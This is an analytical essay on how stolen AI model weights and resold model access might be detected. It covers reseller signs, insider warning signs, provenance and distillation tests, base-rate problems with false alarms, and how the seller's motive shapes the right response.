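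Nobody knows what stolen weights would sell for. In an informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more but gives reasons to doubt it. Free models may be only a few months behind the best closed ones. A thief selling public access to the model could not match the developer's prices. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be more valuable, especially one that speeds up AI research. A state might steal such a model for its own use, but a thief who wants money has to find one of the few governments that could use it and would risk buying it.

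### No known sale of weights

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a sale of a leading closed model's weights to a foreign government. But in a 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A leak earns the leaker nothing and helps every country at once, so neither profit nor strategy explains it well.

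The closest recent case is that of an OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested on 9 October 2026. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The engineer, who is presumed innocent, was booked to fly one way to Saudi Arabia with two relatives three days after the arrest, which would fit either a planned escape or an ordinary move home. Counterintelligence prosecutors assisted with the case, but the material released so far contains no allegation of a motive or of direction by a foreign government. OpenAI says that nobody took weights, source code or customer data.

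The lack of a known sale is only weak evidence that none has happened. In July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, the California broadcaster KQED noted that no rule requires developers to make such incidents public. California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

Developers may not know about a theft either. The Washington Times (2024) published a second-hand account, from an insider, of a laboratory security official who was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared in China. The consultants who passed on the story were baffled that anyone expected thieves to reveal what they had stolen. If, for example, a state with stolen weights would publish a recognisable model one time in ten, the absence of such a model would lower the odds of a theft by only a tenth.

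### What each kind of seller leaves behind

Resellers cannot hide completely because customers have to find and pay them, so advertisements and payment accounts are the obvious places to look. Zhang and colleagues' audit of resellers lists other signs that distinguish them from lawful distributors. A lawful distributor usually names the company behind it, explains how requests reach the model and issues proper invoices. A reseller typically uses its own account credentials, does not disclose its supplier and takes payment through an individual's Alipay or WeChat account. Software is a weaker sign. Eleven of the 17 services ran on free programs for managing access to several models, but anyone can use such programs with their own lawful account.

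Network addresses are also of limited use for detection. Seven of the 26 sponsors of the relay program that Markovic describes sell residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. A provider that blocks only data-centre addresses would miss that traffic.

An investigator can test more directly by buying access from a reseller and fingerprinting the model that answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheap statistical test for this, which also works when a relay sends only some requests to the advertised model. The test has to allow for a relay's hidden instructions and settings, which can change the answers even if the model is genuine. If the model is American, its developer could also send an unusual sentence through the relay and search its own logs for it. That would identify the account the relay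 used, though a large relay has many others.

When a company sells lawfully, the evidence is mostly paperwork. OpenAI's and Google's dealings with Singapore subsidiaries involved contracts and invoices, and company registers may show who owns the customer. The seller usually knows who bought the service but may not know who used it, since a subsidiary can let its parent company's staff log in. Detecting such use requires usage records, which only the provider has.

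An insider who sells weights must access a file that few employees need to copy, so access records are the best place to look. Outside business interests can also be a warning sign. Google traced Ding's uploads only after learning that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as a company's chief executive, according to CBS News. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* adds that he never disclosed his Chinese jobs and that a colleague scanned his badge while he was abroad.

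Unexplained money is a less reliable sign. A buyer could pay an insider with a future job or a stake in a company, neither of which would show up in a bank account until the insider had left. A company that looked only for sudden wealth could also miss an insider who sides with the buyer, since that person may receive nothing.

A government that gives weights to a friendly state may leave no commercial trace, because it needs neither customers nor payment. Stopping a ship helped investigators expose Khan's network, but officials could carry weights on an encrypted drive, so there may be no cargo to stop. The supplier may also have more reason for secrecy than it would with a nuclear weapon, because a weapon deters only if the enemy suspects that it exists, while a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software is more useful if the enemy does not know about it. Evidence of the transfer would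 have to come from informants, intercepted messages or the recipient's own models.

### Recognising a copied model

A buyer can train copied weights further and rename the model, but the result usually keeps many of the original's output patterns. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to two models and counts how often they choose the same next token. Agreement alone proves little, since two of the base models tested agreed 64 percent of the time. The test therefore also compares the suspect with several unrelated models, and classifies it as a descendant only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the others.

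On more than 600 public models, this method found 80 to 90 percent of the descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct. Its accuracy depended heavily on the unrelated models used for comparison. With only four, chosen at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the positive results were correct. Two medical models may agree because both learned medicine, so a general model is a poor comparison for either.

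*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model does not. With 40 random questions, a descendant of one model gave the original's answer 32 times and an unrelated model did so 21 times. With 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, their method detected 87.8 percent of related pairs, with false alarms in 1 percent of unrelated ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the method of Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4 percent. Much of the difference came from prompt format, since many of the suspect models used a conversational format while the originals took plain text. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6 percent and the new one 89.8 percent.

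Both studies assume that nobody is trying to hide the relationship, but a state that had bought weights could try to hide it by retraining the model on the kinds of questions these tests use. The tested models were also small, with at most 14 billion weights. Investigators must be able to query the suspected model, so outsiders could not test a stolen model that a ministry used only on its own network. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using the score as the sole basis for an accusation.

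The developer of the original model has some advantages over other investigators. As Banerjee suggests, it could train the model in advance to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on suspected copies. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method that requires no change to the model. Developers shuffle their training examples, and the later ones leave stronger traces in the finished model, so text from a model derived from the original should correlate with the order of the examples. An unrelated model could match that order only by chance, even if it had learned from the same data. A developer that recorded the order can therefore calculate how unlikely such a match would be.

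### Recognising a distilled model

A laboratory that distils a model never holds the original weights, so the traces are fainter. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that examining the finished model alone seldom works. They compare it with an earlier version and measure which candidate teacher's answers have become more probable under the newer one. This requires the probabilities that both versions assign to each token, which anyone can obtain if the laboratory publishes the weights of both.

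Researchers trained 19 small models on the outputs of three teacher models, and their method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. It was harder to tell whether any candidate had been the teacher at all. The researchers tested this by removing the true teacher from the list, so that any match would be false. The method made no false matches in 19 trials when they had set its threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it made five when the teacher was new to the method. Overall accuracy was 82.9 percent in the first case and 60.5 percent in the second, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

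The method is also harder to use when a model's reasoning is hidden. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but American companies usually show customers only a summary of it. In a test on seven models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the method identified the teacher every time from the full reasoning and never from the final answers alone. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, distillers mostly want this reasoning. An American company could apply the method to its own hidden text, but outsiders could not check the result. The method might also fail on a student that had learned only from summaries.

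Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train some models on the teacher's reasoning and others without it, then check which group a suspect model resembles. Their test caught every distilled model at a 2 percent significance level, but they tried it on only one pair, a small teacher and a smaller student.

When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to models whose history is unknown, the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier Alibaba model ranked near the top. The researchers call these results preliminary, because many models have learned from one another and several candidates may carry the same traces. Even a conclusive result would show only that a laboratory had the teacher's outputs, not whether it obtained them through its own accounts, a relay or a relay's stored logs.

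### Why most alarms are false

Sellers are rare, so even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to resellers. Its detector catches 95 percent of resellers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The provider then checks the flagged accounts for a second, independent sign, which appears in 90 percent of resellers and 2 percent of other customers.

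| Accounts | Resellers | Other customers | Share who are resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 999,800 | 0.02% |
| Flagged by the first sign | 190 | 9,998 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by both signs | 171 | 200 | 46% |

After the first sign, the provider has 10,188 suspects, more than 98 percent of them innocent. Closing all those accounts would anger thousands of paying customers, and investigating them all would take months. After the second sign, 371 suspects remain, few enough for staff to examine individually, though 29 resellers have escaped detection.

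The improvement depends on the two signs being independent. Suppose the first is heavy use around the clock and the second is requests from many addresses. A large company running an automated service would show both. If 20 percent of the wrongly flagged customers also showed the second sign, about 2,000 would remain, and resellers would be only 8 percent of the suspects. A payment from a known account merchant would be a better second sign, because ordinary heavy users are unlikely to show it.

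Detection also works better when resellers are more common, so a detector that is nearly useless against a few careful resellers can work well against an industry of them. Anthropic reported one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If 20,000 of the million accounts belonged to resellers, the first sign alone would flag 19,000 of them along with 9,800 other customers, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to resellers.

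Screening employees for someone selling weights would mostly flag innocent people. If one of a laboratory's 3,000 employees is a seller, a detector that catches most sellers but wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people will probably flag the seller and about 30 colleagues. If nobody is selling, which is likely in most years, everyone flagged is innocent. Tests on models have the same problem. An investigator who checked 500 unrelated models with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would expect about five false matches, so a match is a reason to look for other evidence, such as a payment or a suspicious download.

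### What the motive adds

After a first sign of a sale, the likely motive helps investigators decide what to check next. Bank records are worth checking if the suspect probably wanted money, while personal contacts matter more if the suspect may have acted from conviction. The motive also helps investigators decide what to do about the seller.

| Seller | Response that fits | Response likely to fail |
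|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Close accounts quickly; block payments | Payment to stop, which would attract more resellers |
| Company selling lawfully | Change the rules; make up lost revenue | Prosecution |
| Insider who wants money | Limit copying; reward people who report offers | Diplomacy with the buyer's government |
| Insider who sides with the buyer | Limit copying; watch for undisclosed contacts | Higher pay; financial checks |
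| Government helping a friendly state | Diplomacy over the quarrel behind the transfer; penalties it cannot ignore | Closing accounts |

Resellers are the easiest to influence, because they stop when they lose money. In the earlier example, a relay operator bought a $200 subscription and took in $300 a month by dividing it among customers. If the provider closes the account halfway through the month, the operator has taken in only $150 and loses $50. Closing such accounts before about the twentieth day would make the business unprofitable, even if the provider never learned the operator's name. Operators who use stolen credentials have lower costs, so the provider would have to close their accounts faster. Relays that kept running at an obvious loss would suggest that someone with another motive was paying for them.

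The same pressure may not work on the laboratories that buy access. According to CNN, American agencies say the Chinese firms copy models to save money and reach the market sooner. Those are commercial motives, but relay fees are such a small part of a laboratory's costs that even a tenfold increase would hardly matter. Repeatedly losing its accounts before it had collected enough data would affect it more.

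The White House plans that The Decoder describes all aim to make illicit access to models harder or riskier. Officials intend to share intelligence with American companies, develop joint countermeasures and explore action against those responsible. Sharing intelligence should help most against account sellers, who can otherwise move to OpenAI when Anthropic shuts them out. None of the plans would do much to stop a government that wanted a friendly state to have a model.

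Rewards might work well against people who sell for money, because such people may also sell information. Kazuo Kumagai, who exposed Toshiba Machine, allegedly did so after failing to get paid for his silence. A laboratory could appeal to the same kind of person by paying employees to report approaches from buyers. The reward could be much smaller than the buyer's offer, since reporting would carry no risk of prison. A reward would not tempt a thief who wanted the buyer to have the model.

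### Does capability matter more than motive?

A security engineer might object that focusing on motive is a distraction, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whether the thief wanted money or a stronger China. On this view, defenders should decide what to protect based on what the model can do. Export law already works this way, which spares officials from guessing people's motives.

One way to test the objection is to change the motive while holding the model's capability fixed, and see whether the best decision changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory faces a 3 percent yearly risk that an employee will steal the weights for money and a 1 percent yearly risk that one will steal them out of conviction. Limiting who can copy the file would prevent 60 percent of both kinds of theft. Checking employees' finances would prevent half of the thefts for money and none of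 the thefts out of conviction.

Limiting copying is the better first step because it cuts the total risk from 4 percent to 1.6 percent. The objection is right here, since this would be equally true if the two risks were reversed. But adding financial checks would remove another 0.6 percentage points with the original risks and only 0.2 with the reversed ones. The laboratory therefore needs some idea of why people steal before it can decide whether the checks are worth their cost and the resentment they would cause.

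Motive matters more in dealings with governments. Two governments might plan to supply the same model to the same recipient, one for the fee and the other to cause trouble for a neighbouring state. The danger would be the same, but a better offer would probably stop only the first.

The objection is strongest after a sale of weights. Nobody can make the buyer return the file, so learning why the seller acted can help only to prevent future sales. When access is sold, the provider deals with the same resellers every month and can immediately use what it learns about their costs.
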